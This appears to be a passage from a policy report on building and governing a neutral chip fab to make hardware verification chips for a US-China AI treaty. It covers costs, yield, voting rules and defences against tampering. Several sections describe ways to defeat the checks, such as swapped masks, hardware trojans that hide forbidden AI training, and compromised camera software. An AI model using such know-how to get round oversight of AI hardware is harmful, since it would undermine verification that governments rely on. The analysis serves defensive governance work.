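A fab also uses wafers, gases and chemicals every day. SkyWater Technology, an American foundry that makes 90 to 350 nm chips in Minnesota, names 13 principal suppliers in its *Form 10-K* for 2024. They provide silicon wafers, metals, gases, polishing and cleaning chemicals, and photoresist, a light-sensitive film. Three of the four photoresist suppliers belong to Japanese groups, and none of the 13 is Chinese.

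Photoresist is the hardest of these to stockpile. It typically lasts six months to a year, even in cold storage, while wafers and metals last much longer. The treaty would therefore need Japan's cooperation as well as exemptions from Washington and Beijing. Japan has used this leverage before. In July 2019, during a political dispute, it tightened controls on photoresist and two other chip materials exported to South Korea, and it didn't fully restore the old arrangements until 2023.

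### Licensing a recipe

A fab needs a working process as well as the right machines. Making a chip takes several hundred steps, and engineers have to find settings for each one that work with all the others. A new fab would almost certainly license a process from an existing foundry, as Tata did from PSMC. The licence would have to come with engineers who could install the process and train the staff.

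For 28 or 22 nm, possible licensors include UMC, PSMC, GlobalFoundries and STMicroelectronics. X-FAB, Tower Semiconductor and IHP have processes at about 130 nm. China's SMIC and Hua Hong could license either type of process, but the US government would probably object. STMicroelectronics may be the easiest 28 nm licensor for both the US and China to accept, because it does business in both countries.

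Choosing the licensor also limits the choice of machines. The process settings were developed on particular models, so replacing an American etcher with a Chinese or Japanese one means redeveloping that step and checking its effect on later steps. A fab that wants to combine machines from different countries should plan this before the transfer begins.

The licence should be permanent and allow production at a second site. SkyWater warns investors that if its plants stopped working, a substitute foundry might not have the rights to technology SkyWater licenses from others. A treaty chip fab could lose its backup in the same way.

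Chip designers need a process design kit, a set of files describing what the fab can make. It includes the minimum widths and spacings, models of how the transistors behave, and usually a library of standard cells. Google and SkyWater published an open kit for SkyWater's 130 nm process in 2020. An open kit would let experts in both countries design test chips and search the library for look-alike cells. The kit doesn't contain the machine settings, so publishing it would not reveal the manufacturing recipe.

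### How long yield takes to improve

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, a simple estimate is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of serious defects per square centimetre. A new line might have one defect per square centimetre, and a well-run mature line 0.1.

| Chip size | Yield at 1 defect per cm² | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² |
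|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 mm | 78% | 98% |
| 10 by 10 mm | 37% | 90% |

A small signing chip could therefore go into production while the line's defect rate was still fairly high. Making a guarantee processor would waste many more wafers until the engineers had found the main sources of defects. After the machines are in place, transferring a process and reaching a mature yield commonly take one to two years. VSMC did much better with its first sample lot in Singapore, but it had help from TSMC's staff and technology.

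Keeping the yield high is difficult if the line seldom runs. Deposits build up inside chambers, chemicals age, and machines drift from their settings. Staff at a busy fab notice a change within hours because they measure wafers all the time. A fab that starts one batch a month might spoil the whole batch before anyone sees the problem, and its operators get little practice. SkyWater develops new processes on the same machines as its regular production, partly because constant use keeps them stable.

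An unstable production line would also make cheating harder to recognise, because inspectors would have trouble telling whether frequent strange faults came from a poor process or a deliberate change. The fab could fill its spare capacity with other products, such as sensors or bank-card chips for its members. But Aarne and Petrie want the fab's systems designed to ensure, as far as possible, that guarantee processors match the standard design, and that becomes harder with many other designs and masks in the building.

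### A sizing example

The powers would need either a pilot line or a full fab, depending on how many wafers the chips would fill. This example assumes that every new AI chip gets one guarantee processor. The demand figure is an assumption for a large programme, not a forecast. The processor's assumed area is a quarter of that of Google's first AI chip, which covered at most 331 mm², plus some room for network links.

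| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips a year | 10 million | 10 million treaty chips |
| Spares, inspection and breakage | 20% extra | 12 million treaty chips |
| Chip area | 10 by 10 mm at 28 nm | 100 mm² |
| Chips per wafer | 300 mm wafer | About 640 |
| Yield | 0.2 defects per cm² | 82%, or about 524 working chips |
| Wafers needed | 12 million ÷ 524 | 22,900 a year, or 1,900 a month |

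The number of chips per wafer comes from a standard estimate:

chips per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the chip's area, this time in square millimetres. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge.

A line making 1,900 wafers a month would be a large pilot line or a very small fab. ESMC plans to make 40,000 a month. The requirement would rise from 1,900 to about 4,200 at the defect rate of a new line. It would fall from 1,900 to about 240 if one treaty chip could cover a server with eight AI chips, or to about 390 if every AI chip had its own 5 by 5 mm treaty chip. None of these cases justifies a full-sized fab, so the number of wafers needed is a much weaker reason for spending billions than independence from other factories.

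### What real projects cost

A pilot line is a small production line for developing processes and making limited batches. IHP runs one, and the institute employs roughly 350 people in total, many of them researchers. The much larger FAMES pilot line, led by CEA-Leti, has a budget of €830 million over five years. FAMES is developing 10 and 7 nm processes, so a treaty chip line should cost less to develop, though FAMES, unlike a treaty line, does not have to deliver chips in volume.

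SkyWater is closer to what a small working fab requires. It had 702 employees at the end of 2024, including those at a packaging plant in Florida. IonQ, an American quantum computing company, bought the whole business in 2026 for about $1.8 billion, according to Verdict. That price reflects SkyWater's customers and prospects as well as its buildings and machines.

Bosch's fab in Dresden is a useful middle case because it uses 300 mm wafers and, according to Bosch, makes chips with structures down to 65 nm. It cost about €1 billion, took about three years to build and start up, and was meant to employ up to 700 people.

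ESMC's Dresden fab will cost more than €10 billion and create about 2,000 jobs, according to NXP, one of its owners. Construction began in 2024. MyBusinessFuture reports that the shell was complete by the end of 2025 and that installation of the machines was due to start in the second half of 2026. Production should begin by the end of 2027, and the European Commission expects full capacity by 2029.

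| Project | Process | Cost or price | Time | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHP pilot line | 130 nm | Part of a public institute | Already running | About 350 in the institute |
| SkyWater | 90 to 350 nm in Minnesota | $1.8 billion for the company, including its Texas fab | Already running | 702 in 2024, before it bought the Texas fab |
| Bosch, Dresden | 65 nm | About €1 billion | About 3 years | Up to 700 |
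| ESMC, Dresden | 28 to 12 nm | More than €10 billion | About 3 years to first production, 5 to full capacity | About 2,000 |

ESMC will cost about €250,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity. At that rate, a line making 1,900 wafers a month would cost about €475 million. But cost does not fall in proportion to capacity, because even a small fab needs at least one of every machine, and two of most so that one breakdown does not stop production. A new 28 nm line of this size would probably cost €1 billion to €2 billion. A 130 nm line with some used machines might cost a few hundred million euros.

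Supervision would require more staff. A fab runs day and night, and keeping one person at a post around the clock takes about five employees after allowing for weekends, holidays and illness. If each power kept one observer at each of ten sensitive posts, the two powers would need about 100 observers between them. Automatic records could reduce that number, because software could search them for an unexpected mask change or an unexplained delay. Bosch's Dresden fab, for example, generates 250 megabytes of production data a second.

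### Using or buying an existing fab

A dedicated line inside a working fab would share the fab's power, clean air, water treatment and maintenance staff. The treaty chips could have their own machines for lithography, ion implantation and testing, the steps where tampering is most worrying, and share the other machines with ordinary products. Regular production would keep the shared machines stable. But inspectors would have to follow treaty wafers through a building that contains other customers' secrets, and the owner could still give in to pressure from either government.

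The Pentagon has paid for a similar arrangement at SkyWater. In 2019 it awarded the company up to $170 million for a radiation-resistant 90 nm process, and in 2022 it added up to $99 million, partly for a building extension. SkyWater was still developing the process at the end of 2024. A proven process should take less time to install, but the project suggests even a line inside an existing fab can take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

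Buying a whole fab may be cheaper. SkyWater agreed in February 2025 to buy Infineon's 200 mm fab in Austin, Texas, and completed the purchase that June for $93 million (Qasim, Tyagi and Negi, 2025, *SkyWater's Texas expansion to power next phase of growth*). The fab runs processes from 130 nm to 65 nm. Infineon also signed a long-term agreement to keep buying chips from the fab (Infineon, 2025), so SkyWater had a customer from the first day.

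Buying a fab like SilTerra in a third country would give the two powers a working line, and the seller's orders would keep it busy. Inspectors would have to check the whole plant before it made any treaty chips, and the seller's products would need separate masks and storage. Buying a fab would suit signing chips much better than guarantee processors, because owners seldom sell the 28 nm fabs that guarantee processors need, and those fabs cost far more.

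## How could an international fab be owned, governed and kept neutral?

Once the two powers have a production line, they need rules for monitoring it and deciding what it makes. Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* covers monitoring in some detail. No comparable plan exists for who would own a treaty chip fab or vote on its decisions, so anyone drafting one has to borrow from draft AI treaties and from organizations set up for other purposes.

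### Watching the production line

Aarne and Petrie want the fab's machines locked, where feasible, so that they can make only the approved chip. To make a different design, staff would need a representative of the international body in charge to authorize the change at each machine.

They do not say how the lock would work. One natural place for it is the lithography machine, which could reject any mask whose identity code the body had not signed. A dishonest engineer might copy the code onto a false mask, so inspectors would also have to scan every mask against the public layout. The scan would also help detect changes to the atoms implanted in transistors, which ordinary pictures of the finished chip miss, because an attacker would normally have to alter the shapes on a mask to make those changes.

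Cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc would keep a representative on site. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, is a precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the treaty allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile factories. Inspectors at the gates could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them. Watching the gate would not be enough at a fab, because someone could carry chips out in a pocket or alter them without taking anything out.

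Inspectors at a treaty chip fab should also check that the chips shipped, sampled and scrapped add up to the number on the wafers, because a missing chip might be on its way to a laboratory that is looking for ways to break it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes stock audits and employee interviews among its checks on fabs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests checking that a fab makes only authorized designs or stays below an agreed output.

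Aarne and Petrie propose the measures in this table. What each would catch or miss is mostly inferred from how fabs work.

| Measure | Tampering it could catch | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Machines locked to one design | A swapped mask or an unapproved chip | Malicious software inside a machine |
| Cameras and bloc representatives | Someone opening a machine or carrying in a mask | A change made from a keyboard |
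| Background checks | A new employee with known links to an intelligence agency | Someone recruited later |
| Random routing to separate testers | An altered chip meant for an accomplice at one test site | A trojan that no ordinary test triggers |
| Tamper-evident packaging | A chip swapped in transit | A swap before packing |
| Paid attempts to break the process | Weaknesses nobody had thought of | A weakness the finder keeps secret |

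If American and Chinese teams test a chip separately, whichever team goes first cannot be sure what happened to the chip after handing it over. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared facility where both sides test the same AI hardware together. A treaty chip fab could have several such test halls and send chips to them at random.

Aarne and Petrie would invite outside groups, including intelligence agencies, to attempt attacks and would reward those that succeed. The rewards should motivate independent researchers, but an intelligence agency that found a way in might prefer to keep it secret, whatever the reward. The fab should therefore not rely on the two powers' agencies to find its faults.

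They would also publish the oversight procedures, because the most likely attackers are the member states, which would know the procedures anyway. Baker and colleagues, writing about verification systems in general, are more cautious and suggest keeping some details confidential. The fab could publish its rules but keep the timing of checks secret.

Aarne and Petrie think even an imperfect version of these safeguards would probably make production a less attractive target than other parts of the system. Their argument depends on most of them being largely independent of each other. If one company's software ran the cameras, the door locks and the random routing, an attacker who broke into it could defeat all three.

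### Choosing the staff

Background checks on the fab's staff are awkward because the agencies with the best files are the ones the other side fears. One solution is to let each power reject candidates for sensitive posts without giving a reason, with a yearly limit on rejections so that it cannot keep the posts empty. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule for inspections of suspected sites, where both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the team.

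Handling masks and supervising the creation of keys would be safer if two people from different countries did each task together. A Chinese employee would be subject to a 2017 law that requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and an American might need a licence from Washington to do the job. Hiring citizens of third countries is the obvious way to avoid these problems, but a foreign intelligence agency can recruit them too, and people with fab experience come mostly from a few places, including Taiwan.

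The number of people involved offers some protection against tampering. One manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a mask change, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Regular private meetings with inspectors would give those employees a chance to report something odd. Scher and colleagues propose offering whistleblowers and their families asylum, which could matter a lot if the fab's host government was behind the tampering.

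### Whom the inspectors work for

Inspectors could work for an international body, for each power separately, or for both. According to Baker and colleagues, an inspected state may trust a third party more because it has less reason to fear theft or sabotage. But a third party may take longer to set up, and it lacks a major state's intelligence services. They suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires third-country citizens to conduct interviews.

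An international staff could do the fab's daily checks while national observers watched and reported to their governments. Scher and colleagues go further and would give the US and Chinese governments everything their proposed technical body learns, unfiltered. That would help both governments judge the evidence for themselves, but the companies that supply the fab's machines would object if the shared information included their trade secrets.

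Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable, but they say one may help manage processes and pool resources, and is particularly valuable for complicated arrangements among three or more states. A treaty chip fab would be such an arrangement, because it would pool a lot of money and involve at least the two powers and a host country.

### Three kinds of owner

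A new treaty organization could have voting rules and legal immunities designed for the fab, but its treaty could be slow to take effect. The United States and China signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, but neither has ratified it and it has never taken effect. A preparatory commission in Vienna nevertheless runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. A similar commission could start work on a fab before ratification, though until then its legal protection would depend on what the host country was willing to grant.

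A fab run by an existing organization could use that organization's immunities, staff rules and headquarters. For example, both powers belong to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. But it has more than 190 other members, and most of them would have no stake in the fab yet could still influence the agency's leadership and budget. A fab unit inside the agency would therefore need separate funding and its own board.

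A company owned by the two states would be the quickest to set up. It could borrow money, hire freely and sell other chips to keep the production line busy. But it would be exposed to the host's courts and emergency laws, as Nexperia was, and to American restrictions on companies with blacklisted Chinese owners.

A treaty can remove some of that exposure. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel is legally a company with shares, and its members include the American and Chinese central banks. Its charter, which rests on a 1930 treaty, protects its property from seizure even in wartime. But in 2022 the bank suspended Russia's central bank, so such a charter does not protect a member from the other members.

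A treaty organization could own the masks and the rights to the design and decide who receives chips, while a company runs the plant under contract. If one side pressured the company, the organization could move the work elsewhere, provided it also held a licence for the manufacturing process.

### Votes and vetoes

The council that Scher and colleagues propose for their AI agreement would begin with only two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree to every active decision, and either could veto the technical body. A director-general could make certain urgent changes alone, but they would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them.

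A veto like this would stop either power from altering the treaty chip to suit itself. But if the fab also needed a joint decision to pass a budget or order spare parts, either power could stop it from running. Aarne and Petrie describe the same problem with firmware, the built-in software that would carry a FlexHEG device's rules. If every major state must approve each update and old versions expire, one state can refuse to sign until the others meet its demands. They propose letting a majority extend the life of the existing version.

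Voting rules can give members a veto on some matters and not on others. If a decision needs k votes out of n, a member needs at least n − k + 1 votes to block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one vote too few.) Suppose each power has two votes and a neutral chair has one. Either power can block a decision that needs four votes, but neither can alone block one that needs three. The chair would settle any dispute between them over a three-vote decision, so each power would fight hard over who the chair was.

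Applying the firmware remedy to a fab is an inference, but it suggests a simple rule, which is that the approved chip stays in production until both powers agree to change or stop it. The other decisions could follow the same pattern:

| Decision | Who must agree | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| New design, mask or process | Both powers | The fab keeps making the approved chip |
| Budget | Both powers | Last year's budget continues |
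| Repairs and spare parts | The director | No vote needed |
| Holding back a suspect batch | Either power, for 30 days | The batch goes out unless an agreed laboratory confirms a fault |
| New director | Both powers | A deputy from a third country takes over |

If the approved chip had a flaw, a power that had found a way to exploit it could veto the repair, and the fab would go on making flawed chips. Three of the five votes should therefore be enough to approve a repair once an agreed laboratory has confirmed the flaw.

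Some people might want the wider veto. Aarne and Petrie note that if any major state could stop the system, AI development would go ahead only if they all agreed. If every new AI server needed a treaty chip, a veto over the fab would have much the same effect. But this would be a crude way to slow AI, because it would stop harmless data centres along with dangerous ones.

### The Oxford group's neutral data centre

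Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, which is the closest published model for a shared site. A third state or an international institution would run it, preferably in a country not strongly aligned with either side. Both sides would verify the hardware and guard the building together, and normally nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. A state could then have its AI work checked there without showing its models or data to the other side.

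Either side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if it feared an attack. States could also move some of their ordinary AI computing there, gradually and in step with each other. Any state that broke the agreement would then lose those machines, so each would have a reason to stay in it.

Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start immediately, but warn that some security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They also say the data centre would give its host little power, and even less if several were built in different countries.

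A fab would give its host more power than that because it is much harder to replace. The right to destroy things is easier to apply to a fab. If an army approached, observers could smash the masks, and a specialist could make new ones from the public layout within weeks or months. But if either power could destroy the masks alone, it could stop production regardless of the voting rules.

### If one power stops servicing the machines

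The US government could order American toolmakers to withdraw their engineers, as it did at Fujian Jinhua. The fab would cope better than Jinhua did if its own staff already knew how to maintain the machines and it had enough spare parts for a year or two. The service contracts could also require toolmakers to deposit manuals and software with a third party, which would release them to the fab if service stopped.

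A stock of finished chips would allow more time. In the earlier sizing example, the two powers need 12 million chips a year. To build a year's stock over three years, the fab would have to make a third more chips, or about 2,500 wafers a month instead of 1,900.

Licences that bind both governments for a fixed term would make a withdrawal a clear breach, but they would not bring the engineers back. Software faults that only the toolmaker can fix would still be a danger. So would any flaw in the stored chips, because a fab with failing machines might be unable to make corrected replacements. If Japan joined the restrictions, the fab would run out of photoresist within about a year.

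### If the host is pressed to seize the plant

Immunities would give the host government a legal reason to refuse. But Harack and colleagues point out that a host can always take a site by force, and that every verification scheme has to allow for this.

The treaty organization could make the fab less useful to anyone who seized it. Someone has to certify that each treaty chip's public key belongs to a genuine chip, and the organization could do this by signing the key after the chip passes its tests. If it signed the keys outside the host country, an occupier could make chips but could not get them accepted.

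Five offices in different countries could share the job of signing chips, and any three could approve one. Harack and colleagues discuss sharing keys this way for licences to run AI hardware, and warn that requiring every key holder to agree gives each one a veto. Baker and colleagues note that cryptographic systems commonly let stolen keys be cancelled. The organization could therefore cancel the keys of chips from the last suspect batches without affecting older chips.

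None of this replaces the lost production, which would require a second site in another country. A complete second line would roughly double construction costs. A cheaper option is to pay a commercial foundry to prepare its process and make a small batch every year, so that it could take over within months.

Quiet pressure from the host would be harder to counter than seizure. The host could delay visas for engineers or hold chips at customs while denying doing anything unusual. The agreement could treat each permit as granted if the host missed a set deadline, but the organization would still need the host's officials to respect that rule.

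### If a member withdraws

Requiring members to give at least a year's notice before leaving would give the others time to find replacement suppliers. The departing member should still pay the costs it had agreed to, as ITER requires, and leave behind any machines and process licences it had provided. It should also be barred from ordering far more chips than usual before it left. A fund raised in advance, like the uranium bank's, would cover any payments it missed.

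If the United States or China left, the AI agreement would probably end too, and the fab would lose its main purpose. A smaller member's exit could instead halt production. For example, if Japan withdrew and stopped supplying photoresist, both powers might still want the agreement but be unable to get new chips for it.

The departing member would also take knowledge with it. Its observers would have spent years learning how the fab detects tampering, and its data centres would still contain treaty chips that its engineers could take apart. The remaining members would need a long time to change their procedures and perhaps the chip's design.

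### If a power no longer wants a neutral fab

All these protections last only as long as both powers want them. A government that has decided to race ahead on AI can break a licence, threaten the host or withdraw, and no voting rule will stop it. The usual reply is that the other side would notice and respond in ways that harm that government.

Aarne and Petrie have a simple model that helps to test the reply. They set the value of keeping an AI agreement at 1, and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If winning is worth W, a race has probability c of ending in catastrophe, and the first to break away would otherwise win with probability p, then breaking away is worth

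W × (1 − c) × p

The agreement is stable while this value is less than 1. With the example values W = 1.5 and c = 10%, a government should stay in the agreement unless its chance of winning is above 74%.

The model was not written for a fab, but it can be applied to one. If a power openly blocked deliveries, its rival would notice within weeks and could leave the agreement too. The first power's head start would be small, so p might be near 50%, and breaking away would be worth only about 0.68. The reply works in that case, but it fails if a government cares much more about winning. With W = 3, breaking away would be worth 1.35 even without a head start.

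The reply also doesn't protect against hidden tampering, because a trojan that concealed forbidden training for a year could raise p well above 74% before anyone responded. The prospect of a reply may deter visible interference, but only the checks inside the fab can protect against hidden tampering.

Large stocks of finished chips protect each power against a supply cut-off, but they also give each less to lose by wrecking the fab, because it could rely on its own reserve. Keeping most of the stock in neutral countries would reduce that temptation, because a power that broke the agreement would lose its share.

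Governments could also prepare a fallback that does not need the fab. Cankaya and colleagues propose a data centre device that works without a processor both sides trust, so it could keep some monitoring going if the supply of treaty chips stopped. It would help only if both powers still wanted to be monitored.
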